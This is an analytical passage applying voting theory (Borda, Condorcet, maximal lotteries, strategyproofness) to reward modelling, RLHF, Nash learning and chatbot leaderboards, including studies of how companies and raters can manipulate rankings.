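Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's condition is stricter than it needs to be for its purpose, which is to prevent vote splitting. In an example modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Donald Trump first, 35% John Kasich and 25% Marco Rubio. Trump wins if only first choices count, but Rubio's supporters prefer Kasich to Trump, so 60% of all voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to the bottom of their ballots, Kasich would win. Arrow's condition rules out this reversal, but it also rules out the reversal among the five raters, where C takes no first choices from anyone.

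Maskin's replacement, modified independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the collective order of x and y to be the same for two sets of ballots if every voter ranks x and y in the same order in both, with the same number of options between them. No ballot ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump, so the modified condition still rules out counting first choices. But when the two raters change B, C, A to B, A, C, the number of responses between B and A falls from one to none, so their collective order may change.

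The argument for counting the options ranked between A and B is that they are evidence of how strongly a rater prefers one to the other. It assumes exchangeability, which means that, before we see the ballots, swapping the options' names would not change how likely any combination of utilities is. Suppose a rater's utilities for three options are r > t > s. If C lies between A and B, the gap between A and B is r − s. If C lies above both, the gap is t − s, and if C lies below both, it is r − t. Exchangeability makes these last two cases equally likely, so their average gap is half of r − s. With three options, a preference across two places is therefore on average exactly twice as strong as a preference across one, whatever the distribution of utilities, and Borda scoring also gives it twice the weight. With four or more options, the exact ratios depend on the distribution.

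Maskin proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies the modified condition along with several milder ones. The rule must accept all ballots, treat voters alike and treat options alike. When voters switch from y to x, the result must shift toward x. If separate groups of voters produce the same strict ranking, its top option must also win when the groups vote together. The rule must also be continuous, so that tiny changes in the shares of voters don't make a clear preference jump to its opposite. None of these conditions requires comparing one person's strength of preference with another's, but together they imply that one voter who ranks x two places above y exactly cancels two who rank y one place above x.

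The proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finitely many voters by adding a condition that limits how much a small change in preferences can affect the outcome. The condition about separate groups is also essential, because Maskin credits Gendler with a three-option rule that meets every other condition. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) examines other rules under the modified independence condition.

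Maskin also claims that the modified condition eliminates spoilers, but this depends on a narrow definition. Maskin defines a spoiler as an option that changes the result when some voters move it from the bottom of their ballots to the top. C changes the result by moving from the bottom to the middle, so it doesn't count as a spoiler. Someone who objects to C deciding between A and B would still have that objection.

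### Testing the premise on generated responses

Exchangeability can be a reasonable assumption in AI training. If A, B and C are independent draws from the same language model, they are interchangeable until someone reads them, and the two-to-one ratio holds on average over many draws, even if the model mostly repeats itself.

If we read the responses and find that C is B with a typing error, as in the earlier example, C's place between B and A on two ballots is no evidence that those raters strongly prefer B to A.

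Maskin's reply to such cases is that a society chooses its voting rule before it knows what the options will be, so an asymmetry is as likely to favour one option as another. That is reasonable if near-copies turn up at random, but much less so if the responses come from several models, one of which always writes the weak ones, or if someone with an interest in the result can add responses. The premise also concerns only one rater's utilities for different responses, so it gives no reason to think that the raters who favour A have as much at stake as the raters who favour B, which was the problem in the college-aid case.

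### Sampling as a weight

Maskin's conditions require a rule to treat all options alike. A reward model doesn't do this if the developers draw some responses for comparison more often than others. The Borda score averages over opponents with the sampling distribution D as the weights, so the difference between two responses is

Borda(x) − Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) × [P(x over z) − P(y over z)].

If B is x, A is y, and a response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, the bracket is −0.1 when the opponent is A or B and +0.4 when it is C. B therefore leads only if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. The table shows the scores when the developers draw A and B equally often.

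| Share of draws that are C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.51 | A |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.56 | Tie |
| 33% | 0.57 | 0.63 | B |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.78 | B |

(The threshold is the same however the remaining draws divide between A and B.)

Developers seldom choose these weights based on what people want. The weights depend on how often a language model writes each kind of response and on any filtering before raters see the responses. The Stanford textbook chapter warns that developers may show raters too many long or controversial responses, which changes the implicit voting rule. Extreme weights of this kind also caused the exponential losses under a KL limit described in the previous section.

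Arrow's condition doesn't directly cover this case, because it compares one rule's results on different ballots, and drawing C more often changes the rule while leaving the ballots the same. But unequal weights take a reward model outside Maskin's theorem. With four or more responses, they also violate the modified condition, because it then matters which responses lie between x and y, not just how many. Maskin's defence therefore supports Borda scoring with equal weights, whereas developers who sample responses from a language model get unequal ones.

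### When the comparison set stops mattering

The formula for the difference in scores also implies that the order of x and y is the same under every possible D exactly when one does at least as well as the other against every opponent.

The order of responses does not depend on which ones are compared if raters share a random utility model whose errors are independent and have the same distribution for every response. A response with higher utility then does at least as well against every opponent as one with lower utility, as in the identical-error theorem. With enough data, developers can therefore add responses, remove them or draw them in any proportions without changing the order. If raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly, the gaps between fitted scores also stay the same, because one set of scores gives the correct choice probabilities for every pair. The order can still be wrong, however.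 For example, if all raters overrate long responses by the same amount, changing the comparison set will not correct the mistake.

Even when people share a utility function, Borda may not pick the best response. In the earlier example where B was the best response but hard to judge, Borda picks B only if C makes up less than about 7% of the responses drawn for comparison.

When raters disagree, noise can also make the winner depend less on which responses are compared. The five raters' rankings fit both sets of utilities from the section on disagreement, one with A best on average and the other with B best. The table shows when B beats A if the raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula.

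| | No noise | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A best on average | C is over 20% of draws | C is over 59% of draws | Never |
| B best on average | C is over 20% of draws | Always | Always |

Without noise, the two populations are indistinguishable and C decides the winner in both. With enough noise, the response with the higher average utility wins whatever the developers compare it with. As in the previous section, win rates then depend almost entirely on differences in average utility, so the opponent's average utility cancels out when comparing two responses' win rates.

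### Near-duplicate responses

Including a response twice in the comparison set has the same effect as drawing it twice as often. Language models tend to write many versions of a few answers, so near-copies often give some answers more weight than others.

Suppose first that raters make no errors. A share p of them prefers answer A to every version of answer B, the rest prefer every version of B to A, and all of them agree on which version of B is best. With k versions of B, Borda ranks the best version above A if k is greater than p/(1 − p). Two versions are enough if 60% of raters prefer A, and ten are enough if 90% do. Each inferior version raises the best version's Borda score by losing to it in every comparison, even though those comparisons have no bearing on whether raters prefer A or B.

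Random error protects against this simple case. If the versions of B are so alike that raters choose between them at random, B's average win rate can approach 50% but not exceed it, while A's stays at 60% or 90%. B can overtake A only if raters prefer the best version of B to the other versions more reliably than they prefer A to B.

It doesn't protect against copies in general, as the example with five raters shows. The table gives the fitted scores, with A's set to 0, after the developers add copies of B that raters can't tell from the original.

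| Copies of B added | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |
| 1 | 0.12 | −1.80 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −2.20 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −2.50 |

Adding copies of B, the winner, to the responses being compared makes B lose. A smaller share of comparisons then involve C, against which B does better than A does, and a larger share involve B, which A beats.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define what it would mean to avoid this. They represent each response as a point in a space, for example by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two effects at most:

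- The new response and the one it resembles get scores within δ of each other.
- No existing response's score changes by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the data show the true win rates both before and after the addition. It is stricter than independence of clones, an older idea from voting theory, which requires only that duplicates not change the winner.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard Bradley–Terry fitting fails this test. In the table, even a perfect copy, at distance zero, lowers B's score by 0.19, so no choice of ε can keep the change below a tolerance of 0.1. Fitting makes each response's average predicted win rate match its actual average, and a copy changes which opponents go into those averages. The old scores no longer match the new averages because the raters disagree and no single set of scores predicts every pair. They would still match if one Bradley–Terry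 model described every rater.

Their remedy is to weight each response by how much of the space it represents. A response's weight w is the chance that a point picked at random from the whole space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response in the data. The penalty for each pair (x, y) is multiplied by w(x) × w(y). In their example, three responses at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth response is added close to one of the corners with weight 0.375, it and its neighbour together get 0.42, and the weights of the other two fall to 0.34 and 0.24.

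Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula and each rater's utility changes smoothly with distance in the space. The random error matters because if all raters strictly prefer B to a copy with a typing error and never choose the copy by mistake, even the smallest difference produces a 100–0 vote, and weighting can't make the copy harmless. For example, if the method gives A half of the total weight and splits the other half equally between B and the copy, the copy's weight of 25% is above the threshold of 20%, so B still beats A.

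The weighted method ranks responses by weighted average win rate, so it replaces one set of weights with another. Whether A or B wins among the five raters now depends on whether C represents more than a fifth of the space. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance and reference space. These choices need to be justified too. A strange response in an otherwise empty region gets a large weight as an opponent, although hardly anyone would see it. Two medical answers that differ only in a misplaced decimal point may have similar embeddings, although raters who notice the difference would value them very differently.

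Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on one prompt, "Describe Paris". A small OpenAI model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but descriptions of art did after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards both times. The experiment shows that the problem can occur with realistic text, but not how often it does. The researchers also say that ordinary answers to this prompt may not divide so sharply by topic.

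Maximal lotteries don't completely solve the problem either. Halpern and colleagues write that exact copies don't affect these lotteries but that approximate copies can, however close they are.

### Chatbot leaderboards

Public leaderboards use Bradley–Terry fitting to rank whole chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, the comparison set is the list of models that companies have entered, and each model's weight is how often the site shows it.

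The site has not shown all models equally often. A published LMArena policy gave the ten highest-ranked models a sampling weight of 3, to give visitors a better experience. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that the site showed some models from OpenAI and Google in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They also counted 205 models that the site had stopped showing without notice, while its official list of such models contained only 47. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but others can check these counts.

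If all users' votes followed the same Bradley–Terry model, uneven sampling would affect only the precision of the scores. An AI model with ten times as many votes as another would have about a third of the standard error. But users want different things and ask about different subjects, so the choice of opponents can also affect the ranking.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this on a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. They calculated the ranking with and without each family of models, such as all versions of Claude, and compared the order of the remaining models. The presence of one family moved other models by up to four places. Some of this movement is chance, since removing any votes changes the fit. For 38% of models, however, the presence of some single other model had a larger effect than removing the same number of votes at random.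 They ran only five random trials for each comparison, which is a weak control when the largest effect is picked from more than 50 models.

Fleisig and colleagues then looked for the model whose copies would most improve another model's rank. Adding copies of a model that usually loses to A but beats B can raise A above B. Ten copies of the best choice moved one model from 19th place to 4th, although the average gain was 2.7 places. Real copies would probably have a smaller effect, because the researchers duplicated the existing votes along with the model. With about 70 votes per pair, a win rate has a standard error of about six percentage points. Duplicating the votes treats a lucky result as if it had been repeated ten times, whereas real copies would collect new votes.

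They also tested a defence that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. It reduced the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, to 2.8. The mix of prompts also acts as a set of weights. One model rose from 33rd to 18th when the researchers added copies of votes on Hungarian prompts, on which it did well. All these experiments used a dataset much smaller than that of the main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes. They found that the number of manipulated entries or votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the dataset's size.

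Companies can gain from multiple entries even if users agree completely. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that one Bradley–Terry model is true for everyone and that a company cares about its highest-ranked entry. Each copy of a model collects its own votes, so chance affects each copy's rank separately. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. The copies also change the competition for everyone else, but Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small as the number of votes per pair grows.

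In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, a single copy raised some models' best rank by seven places or more. Large jumps are possible because the models' scores are close. The top model beat the 20th in only 58% of comparisons.

Singh and colleagues entered identical copies of a model on the real site and found that one ranked several places above the other. Arena replied that the two scores, 1069 and 1054, had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the concern, because developers can exploit noise by entering several models on a leaderboard that ranks without ties. Singh and colleagues also found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the best score among them would be about two standard errors too high on average. This advantage disappears if the site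 scores the released model only on new votes.

Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own entries in advance. The site then caps each entry's score at the lowest score among the entries the company ranked above it. A lucky second copy of a model can therefore never finish above the first, so the company gains almost nothing by entering it. The rule can be unfair to a good model if one ranked above it was unlucky, so one version applies the cap only when the two scores are too close to separate statistically.

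This fixes the problem of luck, which more votes would also reduce, but not the dependence that comes from disagreement, because the proof assumes that users don't disagree. If users want different things, two chatbots can swap places in the ranking when a third one joins, even with unlimited votes and one honest entry per company.

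## Majority winners, compromise winners and strategic rankings

The oldest objection to Borda's rule is that it can fail to select a Condorcet winner, even one that most raters rank first, as happens to A in the five-rater example.

A response can lose under Borda scoring even when a large majority of raters rank it first. Suppose a share p of raters rank A first and B second, while the rest rank B first and A last. With m responses, B gets more points than A whenever p is below (m − 1)/m. A can therefore lose despite being the first choice of almost two thirds of raters when there are three responses, or almost 90% when there are ten. But a Condorcet winner never finishes last, because it wins more than half of its comparisons with every rival and so has an above-average Borda score.

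Defenders of Borda reply that a narrow majority shouldn't always decide the winner. Halpern and colleagues say Borda tends to select a compromise that no group of raters strongly objects to. Two of the five raters rank A last, and none rank B last.

### Why noise is not the issue

The identical-error theorem implies that the Borda winner is also the Condorcet winner if all raters share one standard and their errors are independent and equally distributed for every response. If the two winners differ in a large sample, either the raters have different standards or their errors violate the theorem's conditions, for example because some responses are harder to judge.

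Noise can make the Borda and Condorcet winners the same even when raters disagree. The five rankings fit two sets of utilities from earlier, one with A best on average and the other with B best. If the raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, A is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner in the first population, and B is both in the second. Raters in the second population pick A over B only 33% of the time, because those who favour A do so only slightly, while those who favour B do so strongly. The Borda and Condorcet winners therefore differ mostly when people disagree and choose accurately.

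### Young's axioms

In 1974 Young proved that Borda's is the only rule for choosing winners that meets four conditions. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, give the version for full rankings, which they credit to Nitzan and Rubinstein:

- Neutrality: the names of the options make no difference.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, the collective ranking is that voter's ranking.
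- Cancellation: if every pair of options is tied, all the options tie.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters each rank x at least as high as y, then so do the two groups together, and they rank x strictly higher if either group did.

Majority rules fail the consistency condition. Suppose six more raters join the original five. Two rank the responses B, A, C, two rank them A, C, B, and two rank them C, B, A. Each response comes first twice, second twice and last twice, so a rule that treats raters and responses alike must declare a three-way tie among these six raters. Under Borda, they add 6 points to every response's total, so the ranking stays the same. But B now beats A by 6 votes to 5 and C by 7 to 4, so the Condorcet winner changes from A to B even though the new raters were tied as a group.

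A supporter of Borda sees this as a clear fault, because adding a tied group of voters shouldn't change the winner. A supporter of Condorcet can answer that four of the six newcomers prefer B to A, which is relevant to a choice between A and B. I don't think the axioms settle the dispute, since anyone who accepts that answer will also reject Consistency.

Some rules use Borda scores and still always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. Nanson's rule, from 1882, removes every option whose score is average or lower, recounts the points among the rest, and repeats. A Condorcet winner always survives because its score is above average. In the example with five raters, the average score is 5 points, so C is removed with 2, and A then beats B by three to two. Baldwin's rule, from 1926, removes only the lowest scorer each time. Goto and Nakada prove that no recursive rule of this kind satisfies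 Consistency.

### Bland responses

Under Borda scoring, a response that half the raters rank first and half rank last gets the same number of points as one that everybody ranks in the middle. The complaint that Borda favours bland responses is therefore only partly right.

A bland response can win if it is everyone's second choice, like B in the earlier example where Borda's distortion had no limit. But against each rival, two thirds of the raters there prefer B, so B is also the Condorcet winner and replacing Borda with majority rule would make no difference. The change would help only where a majority's favourite is very unpopular with everyone else, as A is among the five raters.

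Some evidence suggests that training makes models' responses less varied. Halpern and colleagues review studies of "preference collapse", in which training concentrates a model's output on a small set of high-reward responses. These studies fit the complaint but don't show that Borda is responsible, because strong optimisation favours the top-scoring response under any rule. In the earlier DPO example, reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 raised B's probability from 51% to 95% without changing the scores. To isolate the effect of Borda, researchers would have to train two models on the same judgments with different rules and compare the variety of their responses.

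### Cycles and maximal lotteries

A developer who wants to follow majorities needs a way to handle cycles. If a third of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever response wins, two thirds of raters prefer the same other response to it.

Maximal lotteries, which also give the best worst-case guarantee of average utility, deal with this by picking a response at random. The probabilities come from a game:

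1. Two players each name a response without knowing the other's choice.
2. A randomly drawn rater compares the two responses, and the player whose response loses pays the other one point.
3. The players can randomise their choices. A maximal lottery is a way of randomising that doesn't lose on average against any opponent.

If there is a Condorcet winner, a player can't do better than always naming it, so A gets a probability of 100% among the five raters. In the symmetric cycle above, each response gets one third. In an uneven cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin of victory between the other two.

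In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, a beats b by 6 votes, b beats c by 24, and c beats a by 10. The lottery therefore picks a with probability 24/40, or 60%, b with 25% and c with 15%. A player who names b against this lottery loses on average 6 × 0.60 = 3.6 to a and gains 24 × 0.15 = 3.6 from c, so the player breaks even. The same is true of naming a or c.

In the same example, b wins under both Borda's rule and Kemeny's, but the lottery picks it only a quarter of the time. Most of b's strength comes from its large win over c, which helps it little here because the lottery rarely picks c.

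### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning, which trains a language model towards such a lottery. The developers first train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a rater prefers the first. It doesn't have to give each response a score, so it can represent a cycle. The language model then writes one response, and an opponent, typically a version of the same model, writes another. Training makes the language model more likely to write responses that win these comparisons, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model. The opponent improves as well, and the process repeats until neither can gain.

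Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, give a formula for the end point, which we can write as

π(x) = π_ref(x) × e^(W(x)/λ) / Z,

where W(x) is the average win rate of x against the trained model's own responses, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Standard RLHF leads to the same formula with a fitted reward in place of W(x). W(x) is itself a kind of Borda score, with the model's own output as the comparison set. As the model stops writing C, B's win over C stops counting.

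The table shows the result for the five raters if the reference model writes A, B and C equally often.

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | more than 0.999 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |

With λ = 1, B is slightly ahead because C still makes up 27% of the output, and B leads whenever C's share is above one fifth. A leads only if λ is below about 0.43. Nash learning therefore follows the majority only if the KL penalty is weak enough to let the model move away from its poor responses.

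### Tests on trained models and real rankings

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proved that Nash learning without a KL penalty produces a maximal lottery, and tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The prompt asked the model for its favourite of three colours. For each simulated population, the researchers generated 2,048 comparisons. They trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with the self-play method from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The first population had the same preferences as the five raters, with blue as A, red as B and green as C.

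| Simulated raters | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same raters without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three equal groups whose preferences form a cycle | Green, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the cycle, standard RLHF settled on green by chance. These results match the theory closely, but the test was easy because the answers were single words and the simulated raters never made mistakes.

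Holliday and colleagues used real rankings from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of four responses, each set ranked by about 17 people on average. They calculated the response probabilities that DPO and Nash learning should produce, with Qwen and Mistral models as reference models, and examined how one person's ballot affects those probabilities.

Nash learning can violate monotonicity, the property that moving a response up a ballot never makes it less likely. Suppose that one of Condorcet's 60 voters, who ranked b just above a, swaps the two. Now a beats b by 8 votes instead of 6. The probabilities of a, b and c were proportional to 24, 10 and 6 and are now proportional to 24, 10 and 8, so a's probability falls from 60% to 57%. The extra support for a against b makes c, which beats a, more likely.

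Holliday and colleagues prove that such failures are possible with complete rankings exactly when λ is below 1/8. Munos and colleagues used λ = 0.008 in their reported experiments. In one CoVal example with λ = 0.01, a rater who moved a response up lowered its probability from 0.59 to 0.45. Among the sets where a single ballot could change some probability by at least one percentage point, about 5% had a failure of at least that size with λ = 0.01, and none did with λ = 0.1.

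DPO is always monotonic and its rewards are in Borda order, but its probabilities often fail another test that Borda's points pass. If a new rater joins and ranks x first, x shouldn't become less likely. Likewise, x shouldn't become more likely if the new rater ranks it last. With λ = 0.1, DPO failed one of these tests in about 14–20% of the sets that were sensitive to one ballot. In one case, the probability of a new rater's first choice dropped from 0.87 to 0.27. This can happen because the new ballot also gives wins to other responses. On the logistic curve, a few extra wins can raise the reward more for a response that almost always lost than for the rater's favourite.

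Nash learning has a more serious problem with training in stages. The result can depend on which group's rankings developers train on first, whereas DPO gives the same result in either order. With λ = 0.01, Holliday and colleagues found that the order changed Nash learning's result in at least 18–21% of all the sets. In a typical affected set, at least 35% of the probability went to different responses.

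They also trained real models. DPO's results were very close to the calculated ones, and Nash learning's usually were too, with some extreme exceptions. Sometimes raters strongly supported a response that the reference model would almost never write, and training moved the model to a different response that had been more likely at the start. None of these tests measured whether people prefer the responses of a model trained to follow majorities.

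### The costs of following majorities

A chatbot trained to choose its answers by lottery can give different answers to two people who ask the same question. That is fine for jokes, but harder to defend for decisions about what the chatbot should refuse to do. If most raters prefer another answer to the one a user gets, that user has little reason to care that the probabilities were fair.

The opposite problem arises when there is a Condorcet winner. If 51% of raters prefer A to its only rival, the lottery always picks A, and the other 49% never get the response they prefer. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) considers systems that offer each user several responses to choose from. It proves that drawing more responses from a Nash-trained model does not, in general, achieve the paper's goal of satisfying users. In the 51% example, a user who asks for ten drafts would get A ten times.

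Learning pairwise preferences is also harder than learning scores. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares the two in a simple case where each of K responses has a true score. A reward model can pool all K − 1 comparisons that involve a response, while an unrestricted preference model learns each pair separately. With the same number of labels, the upper bound on the largest error is higher for the preference model by a factor of order √K, or about 3 for nine responses. Larger errors give the language model more mistakes to exploit. The disadvantage could be smaller in practice, because the paper compares only upper bounds and the simple case has none of the cycles that preference models are meant to handle.

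The sensitivity to near-copies mentioned in the previous section is less worrying than it sounds. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner, and the developers add a copy of it with one word improved. If 51% of raters prefer the copy to A, and it does as well as A against everything else, the lottery switches entirely from A to the copy, but users would hardly notice. This sensitivity matters more when two quite different answers are nearly tied, because a change in support from 50.1% to 49.9% also switches the lottery entirely from one to the other. A KL penalty makes these switches more gradual.

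### Lying about preferences

Everything above assumes that raters report their preferences honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda can give them a reason not to. For example, the three raters who favour A could rank C above B, even though they prefer B to C.

| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| The three submit A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
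| The other two also lie and submit C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

Two of the three would be enough to make A win. The raters who favour B already rank A last, so they can't take points from it, but they can stop it from winning by ranking C first. C then wins, although all five raters prefer B to C.

With these preferences, neither group could gain by lying under majority rule. The three already get their favourite, and the other two already vote against A in both of its contests. But Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if a rule picks a single winner from voters' rankings and at least three options can win, some voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. The only exception is a dictatorship, where one voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

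Maximal lotteries use chance to pick a winner, but they are also open to strategic rankings. Among Condorcet's 60 voters, someone who prefers a to b and b to c can gain by ranking b above a. This cuts the margin of a over b from 6 votes to 4, and the chances of a, b and c winning go from 60%, 25% and 15% to about 63%, 26% and 11%, so the voter's first and second choices both become more likely.

Some rules are still harder to exploit than others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests replacing Borda with rules that elect Condorcet winners, because they are less manipulable. Goto and Nakada cite a study of three-option elections in which Nanson's and Baldwin's rules were less open to manipulation than rules that award points by position. They also cite a proof that finding a successful lie under these two rules is computationally hard in general, but this difficulty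 offers no protection when a prompt has only four responses.

### What one pair allows

A rater who sees only one pair has fewer opportunities to answer strategically. Under Borda scoring, choosing A over B raises A's score and lowers B's, so a rater who only cares which of the two does better does best by answering honestly. Lying can help only when a third response is also competing. For example, a rater who favours A and is shown B and C could choose C, despite preferring B, to lower B's score. But this rater would have to know that A is among the responses and that B is its main rival.

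If everyone who favours A did this in a large population that splits as the five raters do, the average win rates would be 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, in line with the second row of the table. Collecting pairs instead of rankings therefore makes the opportunity harder for raters to see but doesn't remove it. A reward model also generalises across prompts, so raters with an agenda can choose a response that praises their cause whenever they see one, without knowing about rival responses.

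Raters can also exaggerate without ever choosing a response they like less. In the college-aid case with β = 1, showing the grant information narrowly wins, but it would lose if just 7% of the higher-income users always picked the option they slightly prefer. Noise therefore gives strong preferences more weight only if people with weak preferences keep choosing almost at random, which they might stop doing if a campaign urged them to take the question seriously.

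### The price of strategyproof learning

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies strategyproofness in methods that learn a separate reward function for each rater. In its model, each rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and a dishonest rater makes choices as if they had different weights.

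In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, with the features labelled here as detail and humour, one rater cares only about detail and another only about humour. Response a has half a unit of each, and response b has three quarters of a unit of detail and no humour. If both raters are honest, a method that adds up their utilities picks a, which totals 1 against 0.75 for b. But the first rater can pretend to dislike humour as much as they like detail. That reduces a's apparent total to 0.5, so the method picks b. The first rater's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic rater can destroy almost all of the achievable average utility.

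The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem can be used to prove that, with k raters, no strategyproof method (one where raters can never gain by misreporting their preferences) can guarantee more than 1/k of the best average utility. For a group the size of InstructGPT's 40 contractors, that is 2.5%. Picking one rater at random and doing whatever that person wants is strategyproof and, if no utilities are negative, already guarantees 1/k on average.

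Their proposed compromise takes the median of the raters' weights on each feature, because exaggeration has little effect on a median. If three raters put weights of 0, 0.2 and 1 on humour, the median is 0.2 and stays there even if the last rater claims a weight of 10, while the average rises from 0.4 to 3.4. To allow for estimation error, the method chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. The possible gain from lying then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, and the loss of average utility approaches zero as both raters and comparisons per rater increase.

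These guarantees require a lot of data from each identified rater, utilities that are linear in known features, and features the model can vary independently. The result on average utility also assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight in a large group. This assumption fails in the college-aid case, where the median user has a higher income and would rather not see the grant information. A median protects against people who exaggerate a need by ignoring how strong anyone's need is, so it also ignores the strength of needs that people report truthfully.

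Whoever assigns items to raters can also influence the result. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) simulated an organiser who uses people's past judgments to decide who judges which new item. In one test with recorded judgments of chatbot safety, this raised the share of new conversations that the trained model flagged as unsafe by 63 percentage points compared with assignments that ignored past judgments. In three other tests the increase was between 5 and 9 points, and one of these was compatible with no effect. Every judgment was honest, and the organiser didn't change anyone's workload or the demographic mix of the people judging each item. The judges rated single items instead of comparing pairs, but RLHF developers have the same power because they also decide who judges which items.
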